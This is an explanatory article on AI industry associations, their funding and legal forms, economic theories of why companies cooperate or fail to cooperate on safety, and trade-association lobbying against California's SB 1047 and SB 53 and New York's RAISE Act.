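# AI Industry Associations and Safety: Their Positions, Incentives and Voluntary Codes

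## What are AI industry associations, and what do they do?

AI industry associations are organisations through which companies that build, sell or use artificial intelligence (AI) act together. Most are trade associations, which companies in one industry fund to advance their common interests, usually by lobbying lawmakers and officials to adopt, change or drop rules. Others write safety guidance, share information about risks, or develop standards and free software. Large companies tend to join several. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, belongs to at least two associations that lobby, a forum on the safety of the most capable models, and a partnership with charities and universities.

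Most of these bodies promote AI and also say they support controlling its risks. They differ a good deal in who funds them, who sits on their boards and what they produce.

### Trade associations that lobby

TechNet is a US network of technology CEOs and senior executives. It offers members federal lobbying, advocacy in all 50 states and direct contact with policymakers, according to TechNet's *Our story*. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and OpenAI are members, according to *The United States*, a critical account of technology lobbying from the Dutch research organisation SOMO. When OpenAI and the data company Scale AI joined, TechNet president Linda Moore described the aim as AI rules that "enhance our global competitiveness, address risks, and benefit all Americans".

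The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) was founded in 1972, and its members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta. It advocates for the industry in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom. It also runs a litigation centre, which challenges laws in court and files briefs in other parties' cases, and a research centre, which estimates the industry's economic value.

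The Business Software Alliance (BSA) represents makers of business software, including Microsoft and OpenAI. BSA's *Form 990*, its US tax return, shows revenue of about $29.3 million for the year to September 2024. In the same return, BSA estimated its lobbying costs for the following year at about $770,000, under 3% of that revenue. This figure doesn't cover all of BSA's policy work, because the tax definition of lobbying excludes much of what the return lists as educating policymakers, on AI among other subjects. BSA also does work unrelated to legislation, including some 3,200 actions against companies using unlicensed software. Member companies also govern the association. When five firms joined in late 2025, executives from four of them took seats on the board (BSA, 2025).

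The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) has a wider membership of 80 companies, according to US Senate testimony by Flynn (2026), an ITI vice president. They include chipmakers, cloud providers, application developers and frontier developers (companies whose AI models are at or near the most capable of their time). With such a broad membership, ITI can take positions that some members oppose. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, broke with ITI after the council urged lawmakers to drop three bills on chip exports, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

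DigitalEurope does similar work in Brussels. It had the equivalent of about 25 full-time lobbyists in 2023, according to LobbyFacts' *DIGITALEUROPE*, an entry drawn from the EU's lobbying register. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory has described the association as a voice mainly for the largest technology companies. DigitalEurope (2026) rejected that description, saying that large technology companies are a small part of its membership of 43 national associations and 120 companies. Membership numbers alone cannot settle the dispute because they don't show how much each member pays or how much work its staff put into the association's positions.

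One thing associations add to their members' own lobbying is more lobbyists. A 2025 California bill would have required bias tests for automated decision systems. Samantha Gordon of the non-profit TechEquity, a critic of the industry's campaign against the bill, told SOMO she recalled about a hundred lobbyists in the state capitol in the last days of the session, half of them, by her count, working against the bill. Some worked directly for technology companies, others for TechNet, BSA or the state's chamber of commerce. Associations are distinct from political action committees, which raise and spend money on elections.

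### Safety forums and mixed partnerships

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the dated list in the Forum's *Publications*. All its members are companies, and their fees fund it. It focuses narrowly on severe risks from the most capable models, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

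Partnership on AI has a much broader membership and a longer history. Amazon, DeepMind, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced it in September 2016, and Apple joined a few months later. Multi-year grants from these companies paid for its early work, according to Partnership on AI. It was meant to bring companies, civil society groups and academics together to work out good practice, and its partners still come from all three groups. *PAI annual report 2025* (Partnership on AI, 2026) lists Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as partners, along with the American Civil Liberties Union, the Ada Lovelace Institute, UNICEF, the BBC and many universities, but not Anthropic. Corporate money made up 53% of revenue and philanthropy 47%. In December 2025 an Apple executive chaired the board, whose other members included people from Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI, the Ford Foundation,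 Brown University and the Brookings Institution.

Partnership on AI mainly produces guidance. In 2023 it published a framework for synthetic media (images, sound and video that AI generates or alters) and guidance on safely deploying foundation models (the large general-purpose models on which other products run). It has since examined how 13 model providers, including Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, document the effects of their models after release. Smith (2026) reports in *Report on foundation model impacts released* that more is known than ever about how people use the models and about possible effects on work, but that the prevalence of harms and serious incidents remains unknown. The partnership can draw attention to such gaps but has no power to make providers fill them.

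Some participants have doubted whether the mixed format changes companies. Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned in October 2020. It wrote that civil society had an ever smaller role in the partnership, and that membership had not changed member companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. Its view is not universal, since other groups that have criticised the industry, such as the AI Now Institute, were still on the 2025 partner list. But Access Now had seen the work from inside, and its criticism concerned company behaviour, which the partnership's lists of publications do not measure.

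### Open models and the two legal forms

The AI Alliance promotes open-source AI, including open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. IBM and Meta launched it in December 2023 with more than 50 participants. Weiss (2023) reported in *Fortune* that the founders had not yet decided at the time how to govern it. By June 2025 it had more than 180 member organisations and had become two legal entities, a 501(c)(3) research and education lab and a 501(c)(6) advocacy association, according to AI Alliance (2025).

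The numbers refer to paragraphs of the US tax code. Paragraph 501(c)(6) exempts business leagues from income tax. A business league is a membership organisation that promotes the shared interests of a line of business, and it may lobby for them without limit. Paragraph 501(c)(3) exempts charities and scientific and educational bodies, which must serve public rather than private interests. Donors can deduct gifts to a charity from their taxable income. In exchange, a charity may do only limited lobbying and may not take sides in elections. Companies can generally deduct business league dues as a business expense, except for the part that pays for lobbying, as AI Alliance tells prospective members.

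Splitting the alliance therefore let it raise charitable money for research through one entity and lobby freely through the other. The two are legally separate, but their leadership overlaps. The same IBM executive became founding co-chair of both boards, both times alongside a representative of Meta. In the advocacy association, members who pay higher fees also have more influence. Top-tier members get a seat on the policy steering committee, and those in the next tier get a vote in electing it.

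An association's legal form is only a rough guide to what it does. The Frontier Model Forum is a 501(c)(6), like BSA, and could lobby, but it states in *Our mission* that it does not. It still takes part in policy discussions by commenting on draft government guidance, and in June 2026 it testified at a hearing in the US House of Representatives.

### China's AI Industry Alliance

Outside the United States, industry associations can have closer ties to government. In October 2017, institutions led by four central government bodies set up China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) to help carry out the national AI plan. Luong and Arnold (2021), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance*, counted 567 names on its published membership list, 511 of them companies. But state-owned enterprises and government members held nearly half of the places in the top tier of membership,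 against 9% in the lowest. Luong and Arnold also found that the alliance helped to distribute subsidies. The winner of its 2018 medical AI competition received a cash prize, three years of research subsidies and an investment from a state-backed fund. The label "pseudo-official", used in New America's *Translation* of an early alliance pledge, seems fair.

By February 2026 the alliance had grown to 1,439 member organisations and 45 working groups, and it had published 58 technical specifications in the previous year, according to SESEC (2026), a European project that follows Chinese standardisation. The alliance had also released the second version of a safety benchmark, a fixed set of tests for comparing models.

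| Body | Funders | Legal form | Lobbies? | Sets safety practices? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechNet | Member companies | US trade association | Yes, federal and state | Not a main activity |
| CCIA | Member companies | Not-for-profit trade association | Yes, in the US, EU and UK | Not a main activity |
| BSA | Member companies | 501(c)(6) | Yes | Not a main activity |
| ITI | Member companies | US trade association | Yes | Not a main activity |
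| DigitalEurope | National associations and companies | European trade association | Yes, mainly in the EU | Not a main activity |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | 501(c)(6) | No, by its own rule | Yes, for frontier models |
| Partnership on AI | Companies 53%, philanthropy 47% | 501(c)(3) | Limited by law; advises on policy | Yes, as guidance |
| AI Alliance lab | Grants and donations | 501(c)(3) | Limited by law | Partly, through tools and evaluations |
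| AI Alliance association | Member companies | 501(c)(6) | Yes, for open models | Partly, as industry best practice |
| China's AIIA | Government support | State-guided alliance | Works with ministries from within | Yes: pledges, specifications, tests |

### Positions, pledges, codes, standards and laws

AI industry associations publish several kinds of documents that news reports often treat as the same thing. The documents differ in whose conduct they cover and in what happens to a company that ignores them.

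A lobbying position is a view about what the law should be, and it binds nobody, including the companies behind it. MLex's *Business Software Alliance calls for US AI law 'preemption with precision'* summarises one example, BSA's guidance on how federal law should override state AI laws, a process called federal preemption.

A voluntary commitment, or pledge, is a company's public promise about its own conduct. No law requires the company to make it, and there is no set penalty for breaking it. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments organised by the AIIA. According to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025), these included promises to red-team their models (deliberately attack them to find weaknesses) and to be open about what the models can and cannot do.

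A code of conduct is a written set of practices that several companies agree to follow. An association, a government or both may draw it up. Partnership on AI's synthetic media framework is one example. Adobe, the BBC, OpenAI and TikTok were early supporters, and 18 supporting organisations later submitted case studies on how they had applied it. A code is usually more detailed than a pledge, but it can also lack penalties for companies that break it.

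A technical standard specifies how to build, measure or test something in enough detail that two engineers who follow it should get comparable results. A recognised standards body adopts it, and companies mostly follow it by choice unless a customer's contract or a law requires it. In China, the alliance's work feeds into such standards. A committee under the industry ministry had issued 23 AI standards by April 2026 and was preparing 261 more, according to SESEC's *AIIA Partners with MIIT/TC01 and CCSA/TC602 to Advance AI Standardization* (2026). "Standard" can also refer to legislation, as when TechNet (2025) argued for a "national AI standard", meaning a federal law.

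A law binds every company within its scope, whether or not the company belongs to an association, and a public authority can punish a breach.

Voluntary texts can gain a role in binding law. In the EU, the Commission and the member states' AI Board approved a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, making it a recognised way for companies to comply with the AI Act. In China, according to Singer, recommendations and a self-discipline pledge that AIIA working groups produced in 2019 and 2020 became the foundation for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The same may not happen in other countries, since the alliance works under a ministry's guidance and its pledges reflect which way the government is already leaning.

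### The cost of safety and who benefits

Safety measures raise a developer's expenses, delay its releases or restrict what it can release. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities takes specialist staff and computing power, and holding back a launch until the tests are done gives competitors a chance to get ahead. Some measures would prevent a developer from releasing a model, or its weights, at all. Such limits affect companies that release open weights most, because they cannot recall a model once others have copied it. The AI Alliance's association tells potential members of "a major threat that regulation could significantly block open source AI models".

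Much of the benefit of a safety measure goes to people other than the developer that pays for it. If a developer stops its model from helping someone make a biological weapon, the people it protects are mostly not its customers. Rivals gain too, since a disaster involving one company's model would probably bring public distrust and stricter rules for all of them. A measure can therefore be worth its cost to society and still lose the company money. Governments that want growth face a similar choice. Singer notes that the Chinese commitments lack the red lines, or limits on dangerous capabilities, that are central to the commitments that mostly Western companies signed in Seoul in 2024. Singer suggests that Beijing may have seen such limits as too restrictive while it relied on AI to lift the economy.

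Safety and development can also support each other. BSA's *Membership* page links the two through laws that build trust so that responsible software innovation can thrive. The Chinese industry text in CnAISDA's *AI Security and Safety Commitments* uses the same reasoning, presenting safety as a support for "high-quality development" and self-discipline as a way to earn international trust. Neither body offers evidence that its members' safety measures have increased the use of AI, and both have an interest in the claim. It is still plausible, because a bank or hospital has good reason not to buy a model that it cannot rely on or fears will leak records. But this gives developers a reason to invest mainly in safety that customers can observe, such as accurate answers and secure data. They have much less reason to pay for protection against rare disasters, because buyers can't tell whether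 a company has avoided one through care or luck.

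## Why would rival companies restrain themselves together, and why might they fail to?

AI developers could all be better off if every one of them paid for protection against rare disasters than if none did, so they have a reason to agree on joint restraint. But each also has a reason to let the others pay. Economists and political scientists have described several mechanisms that affect whether companies cooperate. They mostly had farm lobbies, drug makers and chemical plants in mind, so their theories apply to AI companies only as far as those companies face similar costs, rivals and threats.

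### Free-riding

Suppose three firms can each spend 10 on a safeguard. A safeguard is worth 6 to the firm that buys it and 3 to each of the other two, perhaps because it lowers the risk of an accident that would hurt the whole industry. Each safeguard therefore creates 12 of value at a cost of 10. If all three firms invest, each gets 6 from its own safeguard and 6 from the other two, for a net gain of 2. If one firm doesn't invest but the others do, it still gets 3 from each of their safeguards, for a net gain of 6.

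| Number of other firms investing | Firm's net result if it invests | Firm's net result if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | −1 | 3 |
| 0 | −4 | 0 |

Whatever the others do, a firm gains 4 by not investing, because it saves 10 and gives up only the 6 that its own safeguard was worth to it. Without an agreement, none of the three invests and each ends up with 0, although each would have had 2 if all had invested. An agreement doesn't remove the incentive to defect. Once one firm does, the other two are each left with a net loss of 1 and have good reason to stop investing as well.

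This is free-riding, or benefiting from others' restraint without restraining oneself. The economist Mancur Olson built a general theory on it in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), which challenged the common assumption that groups with a shared interest will naturally act on it. His later summary, *collective action* (2008), uses the example of farmers who would all gain from a tariff. One farmer's dues are very unlikely to decide whether the tariff passes, and the farmer gets the higher price either way, so a self-interested farmer doesn't pay.

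Olson thought groups could overcome the problem if they were small or used what he called selective incentives. In an industry of two large firms, each gets half the benefit of anything it does for both, and each notices what the other does. In a group of a million, each member gets a millionth of the benefit, and nobody notices if one doesn't contribute. Selective incentives are rewards or punishments that depend on whether a member has contributed. US farm organisations, for example, got most of their members by deducting dues from the rebates that associated cooperatives and insurers paid to farmers.

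The outcome changes when members have unequal stakes. If one of the three firms valued its own safeguard at 11 instead of 6, it would invest even without an agreement, and the other two would each gain 3 without investing. Olson called this the "exploitation of the great by the small". It suggests that the largest developers will do most of an industry's joint safety work.

For equal firms, the agreement holds only if the penalty for defecting exceeds 4, and companies have difficulty arranging penalties that large. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox 2003) contrasts companies with New England lobstermen, who cut the buoys off the traps of people who overfish. Companies may not destroy a rival's property, antitrust law stops them from jointly boycotting it, and fines would probably worry the antitrust authorities too. A member can also escape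 any penalty by leaving, so in practice an association's heaviest sanction is expulsion, and an expelled firm loses only what membership was worth to it. Contacts with policymakers, a committee seat or early warnings about security threats could be worth more than 4. But these benefits give members a reason to keep the safeguard only if the association would actually withdraw them from a member that skipped it.

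Ostrom, a political scientist, challenged Olson's pessimism with case studies of fisheries, forests and aquifers, which showed that users often manage a shared resource without a government forcing them to. They succeeded where they could negotiate rules, observe one another and enforce compliance. Repeated dealings also help. If the two loyal firms in the example respond to a defection by ending the agreement, the defector gains 4 once and then loses 2 in every later round, so its gain is gone after two more rounds. This threat deters defection only if the others can detect it quickly. Lobstermen can count traps, but AI developers test their models in private, so a rival can't easily see that a test was cut short. Retaliating would also mean dropping safeguards, which would hurt the public as well as the defector.

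### Shared reputation

The 3 that each firm gains from another's safeguard represents the harm it avoids when a rival prevents a disaster. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008) attributes this harm to a reputation that firms share. Outsiders often can't tell a careful firm from a careless one, so an accident at one firm changes what they believe about all of them. After the Three Mile Island accident, the founding chairman of the US nuclear industry's safety institute said that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee".

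Share prices are one way to measure this. Barnett and King cite a 1985 study by Jarrell and Peltzman, who found that when one drug company recalled a product, the shares of 50 rivals fell by about 1%. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company making the recall. A fall in a rival's shares shows that investors expect the harm to spread, but not whether they fear regulation, lost sales or the discovery of a similar defect in the rival's product.

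Baniak and Grajzl (2012), in *Equilibrium and Welfare in a Model of Torts with Industry Reputation Effects*, worked out when a shared reputation is enough to make firms careful without any agreement. In their model, identical firms choose whether to buy a precaution that removes their own risk of an accident. A firm buys it if

C − PL < R(m + 1) − R(m)

Here C is the price of the precaution, P the probability of an accident without it, and L the damages the firm would expect to pay after an accident. The left side is therefore the cost of the precaution minus the expected damages it avoids. R(m) is the reputational loss each firm expects when m firms in the industry go without the precaution, so the right side is the extra loss a firm causes itself by joining them.

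When reputation effects are very strong, every firm invests, and when they are very weak, none does. In between, some firms may invest while others don't, even though all are identical. This result follows from Baniak and Grajzl's assumption that each further accident hurts the industry more than the last, which gives a firm more reason to be careful when many others are careless. But a firm weighs only its own share of the reputational loss and ignores its rivals' losses, so a shared reputation can motivate firms to take some care, but less than would be best for the industry.

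An association can reduce the shared harm by getting its members to have fewer accidents. Barnett and King point out that it can also coordinate lobbying, run joint advertising or give out reassuring information before and after an accident. These methods don't require members to become any safer. Barnett and King found that accidents in the chemical industry did less damage to other firms' share prices after a joint programme began, but earlier studies had found that pollution fell no faster among the programme's members than among other firms. An industry's recovery from a scandal is therefore weak evidence that its conduct has improved.

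### Forestalling a law

The threat of a law gives firms another reason to act together. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) assumes that people who want a law must spend time and money organising, gathering information and lobbying for it. Firms can discourage them by voluntarily providing part of what the law would have achieved, so that the rest is no longer worth campaigning for.

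Suppose, for illustration, that a law would be worth 12 to the public and that winning it would take a campaign costing 5. The campaign would leave the public 7 better off. If firms voluntarily provide something worth slightly more than 7, the public does better without the campaign and has no reason to start it. If the campaign would cost 10, firms need to provide only a little more than 2. Olson expected large, scattered groups like the general public to organise badly, which would make campaigning expensive, so an industry may be able to avoid a law by providing fairly little. This reasoning assumes that people can see what firms have provided and can restart the campaign if firms stop providing it.

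Maxwell and colleagues tested whether the threat of regulation leads firms to restrain themselves by studying releases of toxic chemicals in the United States. They treated growing membership of conservation groups as a sign that the threat was growing, and found that firms responded by cutting their releases. This suggests that a threat of regulation can change what firms do, at least where outsiders can measure it.

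A threat must also overcome free-riding among the firms. In the three-firm example, a firm still gains 4 by defecting. If lawmakers are considering a law that would cost each firm 20, and one firm's defection raises the chance of that law by 20 percentage points, the defector also faces an added expected cost of 4 (20% of 20), which cancels its gain. The agreement holds only if one firm's defection raises the chance of the law by more than 20 points.

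The threat of a law is less likely to deter firms from breaking an agreement as membership grows. Suppose the law would cost each firm 20, breaking the agreement gains a firm 4, and the chance of the law passing equals the share of firms that break it. In a group of three, one defector raises that chance by 33 points, an expected cost to itself of about 6.7, which is enough to deter it. In a group of five, the increase is 20 points and the expected cost is 4, the same as the gain. In a group of fifty, the increase is 2 points and the expected cost is only 0.4. A large association can therefore face a serious threat as a group while no single member has enough reason to comply.

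Lawmakers may not respond to averages, though. *Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies* argues that industry reputation increasingly depends on the worst performer. If any single breach made the law certain, one firm's choice could matter a great deal even in a larger group, but only if all the other firms had kept the agreement. A larger group would therefore still make the agreement harder to sustain, though the effect would grow more slowly than if lawmakers responded to averages. If each firm has a 95% chance of keeping the agreement, the chance that all the others keep it is 90% in a group of three, 23% in a group of thirty and 8% in a group of fifty.

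*Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) offers a different explanation for some voluntary programmes, those in which a government gives firms modest help and good publicity for meeting environmental goals. Governments may use such weak tools because political opposition has already ruled out a tax. In that case the programme didn't prevent a law, since no law was coming. The timing of promises can help distinguish this case from an attempt to forestall a law. Firms trying to forestall a law should make their most demanding promises when a bill has a real chance of passing, whereas a programme adopted after a proposal has failed can require little of firms from the start.

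The wish to forestall regulation also helps explain why trade associations write codes. Nash, who has studied their environmental codes, notes that an association risks alienating its members when it starts to regulate them, and that firms can get much of what its lobbying wins without joining. She finds that codes have appeared in industries that the public and government regard as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

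### Raising rivals' costs

Some firms may want a law that makes production more expensive for their competitors. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) showed that a dominant firm can profit from such a measure even if its own costs rise too. The measure is profitable if it raises the price the firm can charge by more than it raises the firm's average cost. It can be profitable immediately, whereas a price war loses money until a rival gives up. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm.

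Complying with a safety law often involves fixed costs, which don't depend on how much a company sells. Suppose a law requires tests, an outside audit and regular reports that cost every developer $5 million a year. That is 0.05% of revenue for a developer with revenue of $10 billion, and 25% for one with revenue of $20 million. If both had a 20% profit margin before the law, the large developer's profit would fall from $2 billion to $1.995 billion, while the small one would go from a profit of $4 million to a loss of $1 million.

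Hviid and Olczak (2015), in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, found that an increase in fixed costs can benefit a firm even when its rivals face the same increase. Suppose a single seller would earn 36 before fixed costs, and two sellers would earn 16 each. With fixed costs of 10, two firms each net 6. If a regulation raises fixed costs to 16, two firms would each net nothing, so one has no reason to stay. The remaining firm pays 6 more than before but now nets 20, while customers are worse off because they face a monopoly. The firm that sought the regulation gains only if the cost is high enough to drive one firm out and that firm is its rival. If both can survive the higher cost, both earn less.

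This is one route to regulatory capture, where rules serve the regulated companies rather than the public. Voluntary standards carry a similar risk. Robert Pitofsky warned in *Self Regulation and Antitrust* that firms can use self-regulation to damage rivals they fear they can't beat in the market, but also argued that antitrust law should leave room for well-meant programmes.

A law can burden small firms more heavily without anyone intending it, since a useful safety test may cost the same whoever runs it. A large developer's position on exemptions is better evidence of its motives. If the law in the example applied only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, the small firm would pay nothing, and a firm just above the line would pay 1% of its revenue. A large developer that wants safer frontier models can accept that threshold if the exempt firms pose little risk, but one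 that wants to burden small competitors has a reason to oppose it.

### Adverse selection

Membership of a safety programme can itself benefit a company. It may reassure customers and help the company argue in court that it took reasonable care. Companies with poor records can have the most use for both benefits. If joining requires little of them, the programme suffers from adverse selection, meaning that poor performers tend to join because membership improves their image with little effort.

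Suppose membership is worth 5 to any company. A careful developer already does what the code requires and would spend 1 to prove it. A careless one would have to spend 8 to meet the code. If the programme checks its members, only the careful developer joins. If nobody checks, the careless developer can sign, change nothing and still gain the 5. Outsiders then learn little from membership, so its value falls and the careful developer gets less for its effort.

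Barnett and King set out the conditions a programme must meet for membership to identify the better firms. Poor performers must lose more than they gain by joining, while good performers must still want to join. Someone credible, usually an outside auditor, must check compliance. Customers or others must be able to reward members or punish non-members. A public pledge with no checks lacks the audit and probably doesn't deter poor performers from joining.

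In 2003, Lenox and Jennifer Nash looked for this pattern in four trade association programmes, using data on more than 4,000 US firms in the chemical, textile, and pulp and paper industries. Lenox reports that dirtier firms tended to join at least one of the programmes, and cleaner firms tended to join another. The programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members that didn't comply. Four programmes are too few to show that expulsion made the difference, and Lenox presents this explanation as speculation. But it fits the theory, because the possibility of expulsion makes an empty promise riskier.

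Careful firms can also become less careful after joining. Once membership offers some protection against blame, a firm has less to gain from further safety spending, a problem economists call moral hazard. Moral hazard and adverse selection could each leave members no safer than non-members. To detect adverse selection, researchers need to know how companies behaved before they joined, while detecting moral hazard requires following the same companies afterwards.

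### Consensus and the least willing member

An association's members have to agree on a position before it can promise or oppose anything. Fritz Scharpf's *The Joint-Decision Trap* (1988) described what happens when governments need one another's agreement to act, with the European Community as a main case. The resulting policies tend to be worse than those a single government could have chosen, but they persist because those with the power to change them would each lose something by doing so.

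The same reasoning applies to companies. Suppose three members are choosing how strict a code should be, from 0 (no code) to 10. They prefer 2, 5 and 9, and each favors the option closest to its preference. The member that prefers 2 would rather have no code than one stricter than 4, so under a consensus rule the code can't go above 4. Majority voting would produce a 5. If a fourth member wants no code, consensus produces none. So larger and more varied memberships are likely to agree on weaker codes, or on none.

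Association leaders describe something similar. One quoted in The Loop's *The representative capacity of European umbrella groups* said that staff first talk to the disagreeing members away from the larger group. If those members still can't agree, staff either delete the point from the association's response or report that members are divided. A topic may therefore be missing from an association's statement because members disagreed about it, not because they were indifferent to it.

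Not every association works by consensus. *Group talk* mentions the Chamber of Commerce, which settled its positions by majority vote, and argues that such internal rules make lobbying more believable. A politician who knows that members had to approve a position learns something from hearing it. By the same logic, support for a safety law from an association with many reluctant members would be more informative than support from a single company that expects to benefit.

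Money may matter more than votes within a trade association. *One Voice, But Whose Voice?* (2013) compared the spending of 148 major US trade associations with the profits of their industries. Spending rose when the four largest firms became less profitable, but it didn't track the profitability of the industry as a whole. This suggests that large firms control much of what associations do, though spending totals don't show which positions the money supported. Consensus and control by large firms lead to the same outcome when the largest member is also the least willing. But when a small member objects to something the largest members want, an association that really works by consensus stays silent or softens its position, while one controlled by large firms goes ahead. A dissatisfied member can still lobby separately, as Anthropic did when it broke with ITI in 2026.

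### What the mechanisms predict

An association may praise voluntary codes because its members fear a shared loss of reputation, hope to avoid a law or want credit without effort. Each of these motives would lead to the same public statements, so timing, penalties, exemptions and members' conduct are better guides to which one is at work.

| Mechanism | What the association would say | What it and its members would do |
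|---|---|---|
| Free-riding | Safety is a shared responsibility, and each company should decide how to meet it | Agree on few costly duties and weak penalties; leave most joint work to the largest firms; achieve more in small groups |
| Shared reputation | One company's accident harms everyone | Become more active after accidents; press careless firms to improve, or coordinate public relations |
| Forestalling a law | Voluntary action makes a law unnecessary or premature | Make new promises when a bill is likely to pass; do less once the threat fades |
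| Raising rivals' costs | The same rules should apply to every company | Support duties with high fixed costs; oppose exemptions for smaller rivals |
| Adverse selection | Membership shows that a company is responsible | Admit companies easily, check little and expel nobody; attract members with worse records than non-members |
| Consensus rules | Broad principles, with little on disputed points | Take the strongest position the least willing member accepts; see dissatisfied members lobby alone or leave |

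## What do trade associations argue when a safety law is proposed?

Trade associations have opposed most US state bills on frontier AI safety, usually while saying they share the bills' aims. They state their objections in public letters, and legislatures publish each draft of a bill, so anyone can compare what the associations asked for with how the bill changed.

### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which California debated in 2024, was the most demanding of these bills. The March 2024 version required developers to rule out hazardous capabilities in a model before starting to train it. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and any model expected to match their performance. Developers also had to be able to shut a model down completely, and cloud companies had to check who was renting enough computing power to train one.

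A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), with CCIA and TechNet among its members, objected to the bill almost clause by clause. CalChamber (2024) pointed out that developers learn whether a model is dangerous by training and testing it, so they could not make the required finding before training began. It also objected to counting capabilities that appear only after outsiders modify a model, to making developers certify their findings under penalty of perjury, and to penalties of up to 10% of what the developer spent training the model for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. A legislator who wanted the bill to work could act on each of these complaints.

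The legislature acted on some of these objections. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, describes a later version of the bill that covered models costing at least $100 million in computing power, and modified versions costing at least $10 million. The coalition conceded that amendments had dealt with the perjury clause. By September it was objecting to a duty of "reasonable care", which is less demanding than a requirement to rule out a hazard in advance.

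Yet the coalition's opposition hardened. In August, CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024) told Assembly members that no amount of clarification could fix the bill. CalChamber's *Request for Veto* (2024) repeated this to Governor Gavin Newsom in September but added that the signatories would support an executive order or a new bill the following year, perhaps building on federal safety standards.

A second coalition, which included the trade associations NetChoice and Chamber of Progress, asked for a veto. In its letter, NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), the coalition correctly argued that some of the bill's mandates went further than the EU AI Act. According to CSIS, EU legislators never considered requiring a shutdown capability or imposing duties on computing providers, and the later bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan all leave out the shutdown requirement.

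Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He wrote that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The CalChamber coalition had made much the same point in March. Unlike most of its objections, this one was an argument for a wider law. Newsom then asked a group of experts to work out how the state should regulate frontier models.

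### California's SB 53

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, required disclosure instead of proof of safety. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, follow it, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raised concerns. A summer 2025 version also required them to hire an outside auditor starting in 2030.

BSA's *Senate Bill 53* (2025), a letter sent that August, opposed the bill outright. BSA argued that audits were premature because there were few agreed standards for auditing AI or for choosing a competent auditor. It also objected that a company would have to report cases where an employee gained access to a model's weights through a clerical error and changed nothing.

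In September the legislature cut the bill back "to address opposition concerns", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The table compares some of the associations' objections with the September text.

| Objection | September 2025 text | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits are premature (BSA) | No audit duty | The law lost its outside check |
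| Harmless access to model weights counts as an incident (BSA) | Access counts only if it results in death or injury | Companies avoid trivial reports, but need not report a theft of weights that has not yet hurt anyone |
| "Dangerous capability" is too vague (BSA) | The definition of catastrophic risk absorbs the term | Companies have one test to apply instead of two |
| Fines are too high for paperwork errors, and companies need 60 days to correct them (CalChamber, CCIA, TechNet) | Maximum fine of $1 million, down from $10 million; no correction period | The associations got part of what they wanted |
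| Revenue thresholds leave out risky small developers (CalChamber, CCIA, TechNet) | Threshold of $500 million, up from $100 million | The text moved further from what they wanted |

Some of these changes improved the law, while others only made it easier to accept. Clear definitions of what a company must report help both companies and the state. Removing audits, however, leaves the state relying largely on a developer's own account of whether it followed its framework. BSA had a fair point about missing standards, but there were more than four years to write them before the audits would have started. According to CSIS, Illinois has since approved a frontier AI law that requires outside evaluation. The California amendments also removed whistleblower protection for contractors, and the committee noted that this would leave outside auditors and red-teamers with none.

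CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet wrote that the amendments had made "meaningful improvements", but said they would oppose the bill unless it changed further. They still called the $1 million fine excessive, although it is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company in the large-developer category. BSA, Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association were still listed as opponents, but the committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. Anthropic supported the bill, and Newsom signed it that month.

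### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* describes the version that passed, which applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training. It required them to publish a safety plan, report incidents and hold back any model if their own tests showed that it posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

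BSA, CCIA, NetChoice and others sent New York legislators a letter in May, which appears in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*. They objected to annual independent audits, which an early version of the bill required, and to holding developers responsible for what other people do with their models. They wanted the state to act against specific misuse and encourage good industry practice instead.

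In June, CCIA (2025) added the narrower complaint that the bill would have stopped developers from passing liability to users by contract. Open-source licences commonly pass on liability in this way. AI Alliance (2025) also opposed the bill on behalf of open-source developers. After the bill passed, NetChoice asked Governor Kathy Hochul to veto it (Hedger, 2025, *New York Senate Bill S6953B Veto Request*). Tech:NYC (2025), the city's technology association, warned that the bill would squander New York's position as a leader in AI.

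After the New York legislature passed RAISE, Governor Hochul negotiated changes to it. She signed the bill in December 2025 once the changes were agreed, and the amended text in March 2026. This version adopts SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold and drops the duties on audits and whistleblowers, according to CSIS. It also lowers the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

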